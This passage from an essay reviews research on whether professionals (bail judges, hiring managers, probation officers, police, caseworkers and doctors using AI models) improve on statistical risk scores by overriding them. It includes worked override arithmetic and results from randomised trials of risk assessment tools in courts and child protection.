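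The doctors had usually examined the patient and could see how ill he looked, while the rule used only a handful of facts they wrote down. Some rules also include the doctor's opinion. The Wells score for lung clots gives 3 of its 12.5 points if the doctor thinks no other diagnosis is as likely. But clinicians also had more information than the rule in most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl gathered, and they still predicted less accurately. Extra information helps only if it is good and the person uses it well. A doctor's examination probably yields better cues than a psychologist's interview, because a swollen calf is more closely linked to a clot than a confident manner is to doing a job well.

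Forms may have helped the doctors too. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors filled in a structured form, often with the same items as the rule, before giving their opinion, so most of the review tests structured judgement against a score. In another five, the doctors had access to the rule's result. Of the eight comparisons in which the doctors had neither, two favoured the doctors, two favoured the rule and four were ties. Eight comparisons are too few to rule out an effect, but there is no sign that doctors depend on the form for their good results.

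The evidence is mixed on whether people find diagnosis easier than prediction. Diagnosis might be easier because a clot is either there now or not, while a parolee's conduct depends on a year of events that nobody can foresee. But Goldberg's psychologists were diagnosing a present condition and did worse than the statistical rule, and the doctors in Colunga-Lozano's review were predicting the future and did as well as the rules. Many medical prognoses, such as whether a patient in intensive care will survive the week, may still involve a short chain of causes, so the explanation could be right for some of them.

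The rules themselves were probably weaker. Sanders and colleagues included only rules that researchers had tested on a different population from the one used to build them. This is a harder test than most formulas faced in the hiring studies, where the weights often came from the same company's records. Grove and Meehl had guessed that a formula used in a new setting might lose some of its advantage but still predict better than the experts. In medicine the advantage may have been too small for that. Bedside rules also have to be short enough for a doctor to work out in her head, and reducing a score to "low risk" or "not low risk" discards information. Sixteen of the 25 rules came from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum to a yes-or-no outcome, and only one came from a neural network.

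The medical studies are of poor quality, with some flaws that favour the rules and others that favour the doctors. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of their 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 as high risk. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards from the records, when they may already have known who was ill, which favours the rule. One study of leg clots favoured the doctors because it used a clinical estimate of probability to help decide who had a clot. In some of the studies of sore throats and ankles, the doctors knew that every patient would have a throat swab or an X-ray whatever they said. They could therefore clear doubtful patients without putting them at risk, and probably cleared more than they would in ordinary practice.

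The most likely explanation is that the experts are better and the rules are weaker. An emergency doctor who suspects a clot has physical signs to learn from and gets a scan result within hours, so she comes much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions than a parole board does. The rule she is compared with is short and comes from another hospital. The existing studies cannot show how much each of these differences matters, because the two nearly always occur together. A detailed model fitted to the hospital's own records might well predict better than the same doctors, and staff at a bank or university might predict better than a crude score borrowed from elsewhere.

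Researchers are now testing much more capable models. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a scoping review from 2025, covers 56 studies of cancer models tested on patients from outside the original data. Forty compared the model with clinicians (499 in total), and 15 compared it with an established clinical tool. Scoping reviews map a field and do not usually pool the results, so this one does not update Grove's tally. More than two-thirds of the clinicians were endoscopists, radiologists, dermatologists or pathologists, whose work is largely interpreting what they see. In Meehl's comparisons, a person observed the patient, and the question was whether a person or a rule should combine the observations. A model that reads the scan also does the observing, which Meehl, Dawes and Sawyer all thought people did well.

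## Whether experts know when to overrule a rule

Most of the comparisons so far were between an expert and a rule working separately. In practice, a parole board or employer with a good rule usually lets a professional see the rule's recommendation and override it. This improves decisions only if the professional can pick out the cases in which the rule is wrong.

### How often an override has to be right

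Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 parolees and gets 800 right. A board member overrides it in 100 cases, and the rule was wrong in 40 of them. She corrects 40 mistakes but makes 60 new ones, so the number of correct predictions falls from 800 to 780. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction replaces it with the opposite one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

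The board member in this example finds the rule's mistakes twice as often as chance would, but her overrides still reduce the number of correct decisions. The rule is wrong in only 200 of the 1,000 cases, so someone who overrode it in 100 cases at random would be right about 20 times, and the number of correct decisions would fall from 800 to about 740. Improving on a rule gets harder as the rule gets better. If the rule were right 95% of the time, she would have to find its mistakes ten times as often as chance to match its accuracy.

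When a rule gives a probability, an expert can work out how strong her evidence must be to justify overruling it. Suppose the rule gives a prisoner a 55% risk of violating parole, or odds of 11 to 9. At his hearing, she notices something that, among men with his score, is 1.5 times as common in those who keep the conditions as in those who violate them. The odds of a violation become 11 to 13.5, a risk of 45%, so she should now predict that he will keep the conditions. If the rule had given him a 95% risk, the same observation would lower it only to 93%. To change that prediction, she would need evidence more than 19 times as common among the men who keep the conditions. A broken leg is strong enough evidence to overrule a confident prediction that someone will go to the cinema, but a good impression at a hearing is not strong enough to overrule a 95% risk of violation.

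A parole board member may also override a rule with a 50% cut-off for the risk of violation because she thinks a violation is worse than holding a man who would have kept the conditions. It would then be better to lower the cut-off for everyone. Researchers who study overrides therefore have to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about risk.

### Clinicians and probation officers who saw the score

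In early experiments, researchers gave clinicians a rule's result and let them use it as they liked. Some of Goldberg's judges, who were distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, received the rule's score for each profile. According to the 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, this improved their diagnoses, but they would have done even better by always following the rule. The review also describes a study by Leli and Filskov, in which a rule for detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Among clinicians who saw the rule's result, the inexperienced ones were right in 68% of cases and the experienced ones in 75%. For every 100 patients, harmful overrides therefore outnumbered useful ones by 15 among the inexperienced clinicians and by 8 among the experienced ones.

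Clinicians in both studies worked from test results alone, so they had almost no chance of discovering a broken leg. Probation officers have a better chance because they meet the people they assess. Many in Canada use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, which scores an offender on 43 items such as past convictions, employment and drug problems. A total of 11 to 19 puts him at moderate risk, and 20 to 29 at high risk. The officer can move him to a different category if she thinks the score leaves out something important.

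*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) reviews the research on these overrides, most of which counts against them. In a study of 38,689 offenders assessed with an Ontario version of the tool, the score had an AUC of 0.740 and the override 0.456. The gap probably exaggerates the harm. If the lower figure describes the overrides alone, it was bound to be close to 0.5, because officers leave most people in their original category, so most pairs of offenders are tied. But a figure below 0.5 means that when officers did move people, they tended, if anything, to move them in the wrong direction. In another study, overrides improved the predictions, but the study included only 19 overrides.

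Officers usually change the risk categories of between 6.5% and 16.5% of adults, more often upwards than downwards. In one sample of sex offenders they changed half, and 98.8% of those changes were upwards. Some studies find that overrides are most common when a score is within a point or so of the next category, where in principle weak evidence is enough to justify a change. But the facts that prompt officers to override often don't predict reoffending.

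Some of these overrides may not be predictions. Frechette and Lussier examined the files of 15,744 offenders in Quebec and found that officers rarely overrode the score, and did so in a few particular combinations of circumstances. They conclude that officers override it when the predicted risk does not match how they think the offender needs to be managed. An officer might rate a low-scoring man as high risk to get him closer supervision. Checking whether he reoffends is then an unfair test of the officer's judgement, though a parole board that later reads his file may take the rating as a prediction.

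### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers sometimes see outcomes only for the cases that received a certain decision, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, when a judge detains a defendant whom a rule would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved. The problem doesn't arise when an officer moves a man into a higher risk category, because researchers can still find out whether he reoffends.

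Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants with low risk scores, and 120 of the 800 (15%) commit misconduct, meaning that they miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. A rule that released everyone with a low score would also release the 200 whom the judges held. If the judges had no good reason for holding them, about 15% of the 200 would have committed misconduct, and the rule's overall rate would also be about 15%. If the judges had noticed real warning signs, the rate among the 200 might have been 30%, which would raise the rule's overall rate to 18%. The court's records would be the same in either case, because the 200 were never released.

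Many courts assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this almost random assignment to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient colleague releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 16.5%. The rate rises by 1.5 points when releases rise by 10 points, so a judge who released all low-scoring defendants would be expected to see a rate of about 18%. With dozens of judges, researchers can fit a line through all their rates and extend it to 100% released. The estimate is fairly reliable if some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, but much less so if even the most lenient judge releases far fewer.

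Researchers can then compare each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she releases 70% of her defendants, they find the cutoff score that 70% of defendants fall below and estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released exactly those people. If the defendants she releases commit less misconduct than that, she chose better than the score did. Without a fixed release rate, a strict judge would look accurate because she released so few people. Fixing the rate also keeps differences in values from affecting the comparison, since a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does will match it even if she is more lenient.

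What one can conclude depends heavily on random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues analysed the data without relying on it, they allowed for the possibility that the detained defendants would all have behaved well if released, or all badly. The share of judges doing worse than the score could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the assignment of New York City bail cases to lenient and strict judges to compare the judges with an algorithm. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those releases were known. The algorithm then chose which of these defendants to detain as well, until it had detained as many people as the stricter judges did. In one of their simulations, releasing people by predicted risk would have cut crime by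 up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A model of the judges' decisions suggested that they were mistaking noise for signal, as one would expect from Goldberg's work on clinicians.

Those judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study does not show how they would have used them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that a tool can predict better than unaided judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

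Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a report grading each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and on the risk of missing court. The algorithm recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who score a 6 for new arrests. The 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

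On average, these overrides made the decisions worse. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of about 15%, than if the judges had released the same number of people in order of their scores. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have had less misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm equally often, and for defendants who were much alike on the recorded facts it uses. They differed in how they used the rest of the report, such as a description of the charges or an officer's note about mental illness. To check this, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as psychologists had done in judgemental bootstrapping. What the model left out was mostly useful knowledge for the better judges,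 who outperformed it, and mostly noise for the worse judges, who did worse than it.

Some of that noise is easy to recognise. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to the aggravating factors that staff had noted. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more to demographics such as race.

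The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't defend their decisions by citing other aims. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The setting gives more reason for caution, because judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They therefore had little opportunity to learn anything that was not on paper. Judges who questioned defendants at length would know more, but they might not predict better, since clinicians did relatively worse against rules when they had an interview.

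Letting the best 10% of judges override the score and making the rest follow it would be difficult, because it is hard to tell who the best judges are. The best judges had about the same experience and political affiliations as the rest, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The average judge made only about 110 overrides in three and a half years, and Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on, although they can estimate roughly how many good judges there are.

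### Hiring managers

Employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so studies of hiring face the selective labels problem too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, avoided this problem by comparing managers who often overruled a test with managers who seldom did.

The data come from 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Training took weeks, yet half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. They adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Among workers whose jobs had ended, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. After a location introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer than before.

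For each person a manager hires, Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for every better-rated applicant who goes without a job. Suppose six people apply for two jobs, three rated green (the best), two yellow and one red. A manager who hires one green and one yellow makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring the red and a yellow would have made seven, the most possible, so her exception rate is 2/7, or 29%. The average rate was 22%, and it varied a good deal between managers.

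Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even in comparisons between managers at the same location and with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The managers also did not seem to be giving up length of service for speed, since exceptions were not associated with higher output in the firms that recorded output per hour.

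This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but not that all of them were. A manager with a high exception rate may make some excellent choices among many bad ones. The firms' records also did not include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow, she would appear to have made an exception even though she had followed the test. Locations with unattractive jobs would have more of these false exceptions and would also lose workers faster, which could produce the same pattern without any bad judgement. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem, but a job can still become less attractive from one month to the next.

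### Police and domestic abuse

When police in England and Wales attend a domestic abuse incident, an officer asks the victim 28 standard questions to help predict serious violence. The officer then classes the case as standard, medium or high risk, without a formula for combining the answers. High-risk victims receive protective services.

*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) reports results from about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester. The officers' predictions had an AUC of 0.515. They rated as high risk only 11% of the cases in which the police had to return within a year because of serious violence or a sexual offence. The AUC implies that they gave the same rating to about 8% of the other cases, so the rating gave the services little help in deciding whom to protect. A statistical model reached an AUC of 0.60 with the answers to the same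 questions and 0.64 with police records. The comparison reduces the officers' three grades to two, which puts them at a slight disadvantage but cannot explain such a poor result.

Selective labels take an unusual form here because the police learn what happened in every case, but successful prevention makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm, as it does in hospitals that act on their risk ratings. Officers are not assigned to incidents at random, so the researchers could not use the method used for bail judges. They instead used similar cases to estimate how much intervention had changed the risk in each case, and therefore what would probably have happened without it. With this correction, the officers looked somewhat better, but still poor. The correction is reliable only if the cases that received help were like cases with similar recorded facts that did not.

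Officers overreacted to dramatic facts, such as an injury or a threat to kill. They also gave no weight to the abuser's drug and alcohol problems, which do predict further violence and are present in nearly 40% of incidents. Few could remember any training in risk assessment, and they rarely learned how their cases turned out, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

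Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, find that the more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that the questionnaire does not capture, while the less skilled officers also used such information but became less accurate. Bail judges in an American city showed the same division, although they had a different job and different training, and the researchers used a different method. Extra information seems to help a minority of professionals and mislead many of the others.

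### Where discretion seems to help

A study by Finkelstein and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues, gives a further hint that expertise can justify departing from a rule. It found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably want the best for their own families, so they may know when a guideline does not fit, though they may also just be more confident. Another study they cite, by Abaluck and others, suggests otherwise for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It found that most departures from the treatment guidelines did not match any measurable difference in how much patients stood to benefit.

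The most detailed evidence that discretion can be useful comes from Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk of dropping out for advisers. An adviser then meets the student and decides what to do, such as correcting a course schedule or suggesting career counselling. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, about half received closer advising of this kind. After four years their grade averages were 0.16 points higher than the other students', and after six years more of them had graduated.

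Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to find out how much the advisers' own judgement had contributed. Five advisers had held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used in each. If an adviser relies only on facts such as school grades, test scores and family income, then when two students match on those facts, her choice of which one to send to an instructor should be unrelated to how each goes on to do. A relation between the two suggests that she knew something more. Five kinds of intervention showed such a relation, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes fit this, since they often mention money troubles, family circumstances or career plans that were missing from the software's data.

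Passing this test makes it only plausible that the advisers used expertise, because an intervention can pass without any. If seeing an instructor raises everyone's grades, students who saw one will do better than similar students who did not, even if the adviser picked them at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no one can establish expert targeting from observational data alone. They also did not have the software's risk predictions for these students, so they used the facts recorded at enrolment instead. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the wider trial where the programme had significant benefits, so its advisers may have been unusually good.

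The advisers, however, had a different task from the judges and managers. When the software flagged a student who might be in trouble, the advisers had to find out why and choose a remedy. They rarely contradicted a prediction, and even Meehl thought experts were indispensable for such open-ended work. The study is therefore consistent with the poor record of overrides in bail and hiring, where professionals replaced the score's prediction with their own.

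### People working with AI models

The arithmetic of overrides also applies when the adviser is an AI model. Suppose a doctor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly on her own, a model answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they agree on 62 and are right in 56 of those. They disagree on the other 38, and the model is right in 24 of those.

| How the doctor settles the 38 disagreements | Correct answers in 100 |
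|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 80 |
| Keeps her own answer in the 10 cases where she is surest, and is right in 8 of them | 86 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 94 |

To do better than the model alone, she has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) correctly. If she were the one who was right 80% of the time, she could get 24 right by ignoring the model, and any good advice she took from it would be a gain. When the model is more accurate than she is, she has to defer to it most of the time, which experts in particular dislike doing.

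The experiments fit this account. Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 of them in 2024 and found that, on average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to the summary in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), collaboration improved results when people outperformed the model and worsened them when the model did better.

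The epocrates piece describes an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who think that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who supervise it. In their starkest example, GPT-4 had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76%. The physicians could have matched the model by adopting its answers, but some of the gap may have come from how they phrased their questions rather than from overruling good advice. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, which is a reason to check their choice of studies, though the general pattern does not depend on their article.

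Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and the two work best together. Agarwal and others found that an algorithm read chest X-rays better than almost two-thirds of radiologists. However, showing radiologists its predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless they also had information about the patient's context.

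Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so a doctor is now more likely to be working with a model that diagnoses better than she does. The 106 experiments suggest that her supervision is most likely to lower accuracy in that situation. But nearly all the medical studies used written cases or simulated patients. In a written case, the doctor and the model get the same facts, and she has nothing else to observe. With a real patient, she may notice that he is confused or in more pain than he admits. Written cases cannot test whether she would then know when to overrule the model.

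## What changes when an assessment tool is put into use

A tool's accuracy on past cases does not show what will happen once a court or an agency adopts it. For the tool to help, staff have to look at the result and sometimes act on it, and their decisions have to affect what happens to people. Most of the expected benefit can be lost at these steps.

Suppose a court handles 1,000 arrests, and in 300 of them a score recommends a different decision from the one the judges would have made without it. The judges look at the score in 70% of cases, so they see 210 of these disagreements. They follow the score in a third of those, which changes 70 decisions. If changing a bail decision changes the behaviour of one defendant in ten, 7 defendants behave differently. If the score were binding, 300 decisions would change and 30 defendants would behave differently. The score's accuracy determines whether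 these changes are improvements, but does not increase their number.

### Adoption and consultation

Abrams and four colleagues offered sentence-prediction software to public defenders, the lawyers who represent people too poor to hire one. The lawyers had expressed strong interest, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) gives several explanations, including settled working habits and doubts about the benefit. Some lawyers also distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they knew. They treated every client as a possible broken-leg case, in which such a fact would justify overriding the prediction, even though the algorithm's predictions were better than their intuition.

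Judges in Pennsylvania responded similarly to a tool meant to help them find candidates for alternatives to ordinary sentences. Civil liberties groups had opposed the tool because they expected it to worsen racial bias. But *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The interviews cannot prove that the tool had no effect, because people may not notice what influences them. They do show that a legislature or commission cannot assume judges will use a tool just because it exists.

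Staff consult a score more often when it is part of a meeting they already hold. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a child protection tool in which teams of social workers looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, although they were not required to.

### What caseworkers do with a score

Seeing a score can be very different from using it, as recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show. Teams of caseworkers in the county meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, and randomly assigned some teams to see it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports,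 some with the score and some without.

The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, reached a provisional decision, and only then looked at the score, which ran from 1 to 20. If it fitted their decision, they said so and moved on. They found middling scores useless. "I don't know what that means," one caseworker said of a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate, but none did, and the caseworkers discussed only the score.

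When the score contradicted their decision, the caseworkers usually explained it away. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it missed the context. Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so it could not reflect a child's new injury or a recent divorce. Others were guesses. For example, caseworkers sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, which did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards intervening.

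The researchers also found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and took this to confirm that the scores had little influence. This is a weak test because caseworkers and the model both consider a family's history, so their conclusions could be correlated even if no caseworker saw a score. Comparing teams that had the score with teams that did not is more informative, and the wider trial in the county suggested that teams with the score investigated slightly more of the high-risk cases. The transcripts are better evidence about the caseworkers' reasoning, but they come from the first months of the tool's use in one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

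### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychological research showing that people can be either reluctant or eager to take advice from algorithms. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who see an algorithm make mistakes then give its forecasts less weight, even if it is still more accurate than the human alternative. In experiments on algorithm appreciation, lay participants give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to equivalent advice from other people.

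The findings are compatible because the experiments test different situations. People who know nothing about an adviser's record may reasonably expect a computer to be good at estimates, but after watching it fail, they may hold the failure against it more than they should. *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* also attributes much of the apparent contradiction to context.

A judge who has used a score for several years is in the second situation, and the mistakes she sees are a biased sample. She may well hear about it if a man she released with a low score commits a robbery, but she never finds out whether a man she detained because of his high score would have behaved well. Experience could therefore turn her against recommendations to release people, however accurate they are. But this is conjecture, and the public defenders and the Colorado caseworkers mostly objected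 to the information the algorithm lacked, rather than to mistakes they had seen it make.

In laboratory studies of crime prediction, an algorithm's advice has modest effects on people's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, participants who received advice predicted better than those who didn't, but still did much worse than the algorithm alone.

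Lee and colleagues tested how a score influences experts in a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data, and the models were about equally accurate overall. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applications. The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw. Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

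Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. However, the margin of error runs up to about 1.1 percentage points, so the scores could have had more influence than that suggests. For an applicant with a 4% chance of admission, an extra percentage point would be a large gain. The study also had no group of applications without a score, so it cannot show the overall effect of providing scores. The scores were predictions of the university's own admissions decisions, as in judgemental bootstrapping. An officer who has read the essays and recommendation letters has little reason to change her mind because a model of her office's past choices gives an applicant a 7 instead of a 6.

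### Scores in court

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of what happened when criminal justice agencies adopted risk assessment tools. The odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of offenders would have been incarcerated without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies that about 30% were incarcerated with one. If 30% would have reoffended without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 implies that about 27% did with one.

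Viljoen and colleagues considered the evidence for these gains weak. None of the studies assigned the tool at random, and more than half were at serious risk of bias. Such studies often compare the years before and after an agency adopts a tool, but an agency that wants to lock up fewer people may change several other policies at the same time. Incarceration would then fall whether or not anyone used the score.

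Randomised trials avoid this problem. The first in a court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, and tested the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to grade the risks of a new arrest and a missed court date from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. A local framework turns the grades into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the court official deciding on bail received the assessment.

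The assessment changed decisions. When the official had it, 45% of defendants with a grade of 5 for new arrests got a signature bond, which requires no payment, compared with 58% when he did not. Most of the others had to pay bail of up to $500. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or new crime. There was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it.

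Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the grades did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to have little effect on conduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but behave well if they had to pay. Among defendants with a grade of 5, the assessment moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, the change would have prevented less than one offence per 100 defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count 1,891 cases in the trial. That is enough to rule out a dramatic improvement, but not a fall in new crime of two or three percentage points, let alone one of less than a point.

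A later trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties covered 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided about bail from written files, without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, break the cases down by what the assessment recommended and what the judge did, and their figures imply the following results:

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
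| Judge demanded cash, among cases where the assessment recommended release without it | 80% | 72% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation, all cases | 42% | 48% |
| New arrest within two years, all cases | 16% | 17% |

The second row shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Judges who saw the recommendation matched it in 48% of cases, but they would have matched it in 42% without seeing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that judges in Dane County who had the assessment matched it 70% of the time, but much of that agreement was probably coincidence too.

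The Utah result is mildly encouraging. With the assessment, about 5 more defendants in every 100 avoided cash bail, and the rise in new arrests was small enough to be due to chance. This is an improvement if cash bail is harmful in itself.

### Why accurate predictions may not help

Imai and colleagues explain how a score can be accurate and still be of little use for deciding whom to intervene with. They divide defendants into four types by what each would do with and without cash bail:

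| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A perfect risk score would give the same high grade to all defendants who would be arrested again if released without bail, whether or not bail would prevent the arrest. Bail is justified only for those whose arrest it would prevent. In Dane County they were apparently about one defendant in 20, so even a judge who followed a perfect score would mostly have imposed bail on people whose conduct it did not change. Whether detention is worthwhile is a separate question, since it physically prevents most new crimes while it lasts.

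### Kentucky and Virginia

Larger policy changes have had similarly modest results. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases to see what followed. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly, according to her abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). Presumably many of the defendants excused from bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

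In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain drug and property crimes. A low score makes an offender eligible for an alternative sentence, and *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of those who qualified for assessment in 2016 had one. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. Yet neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, for example by being lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated high risk. They may have had aims other than preventing crime.

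In an earlier version of the study, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Kentucky's judges had also gradually returned to their old habits, so a trial of only a few months may overstate a tool's long-term effect.

### Scores in child protection

The best results so far come from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases and about 170 workers, using a score much like the one in Douglas County. The teams deciding whom to investigate could consult the score for only some families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those in the control group, although the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups.

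When teams could see the score, they investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in good health. Seeing the score did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills infer from notes of the teams' discussions that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had recently changed. The improvement was largest in complicated cases.

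This explanation is attractive, but the researchers arrived at it by looking for patterns after the fact. Injuries serious enough to need hospital care are also uncommon, so the 21% may rest on a fairly small number of children. Seeing the same effect elsewhere would be reassuring, but the Douglas County trial could not test for it because the pandemic disrupted the trial and left it too small to detect effects on children.

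A second trial, in Northampton County, did find benefits. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, staff did act on its ranking, and more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care. Little changed for the other children. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, but these are a weaker measure than hospital records because neighbours and teachers have less to report about parents whose child is in foster care.

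*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), an observational study of 121 counties, found a much smaller change. Confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1% in counties that adopted such tools. Investigators decide what to confirm, so the figure may reflect a change in their decisions rather than in how parents treated their children.

Child protection differs from bail in ways that could explain its better results. An investigator who visits a home can remove a child from danger or arrange help, whereas cash bail seems to change the conduct of few defendants. Caseworkers also have fresh information that the score lacks, and they discuss it as a group. But nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and two successful trials are too few to show which matter.

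### Complacency, alert fatigue and loss of skill

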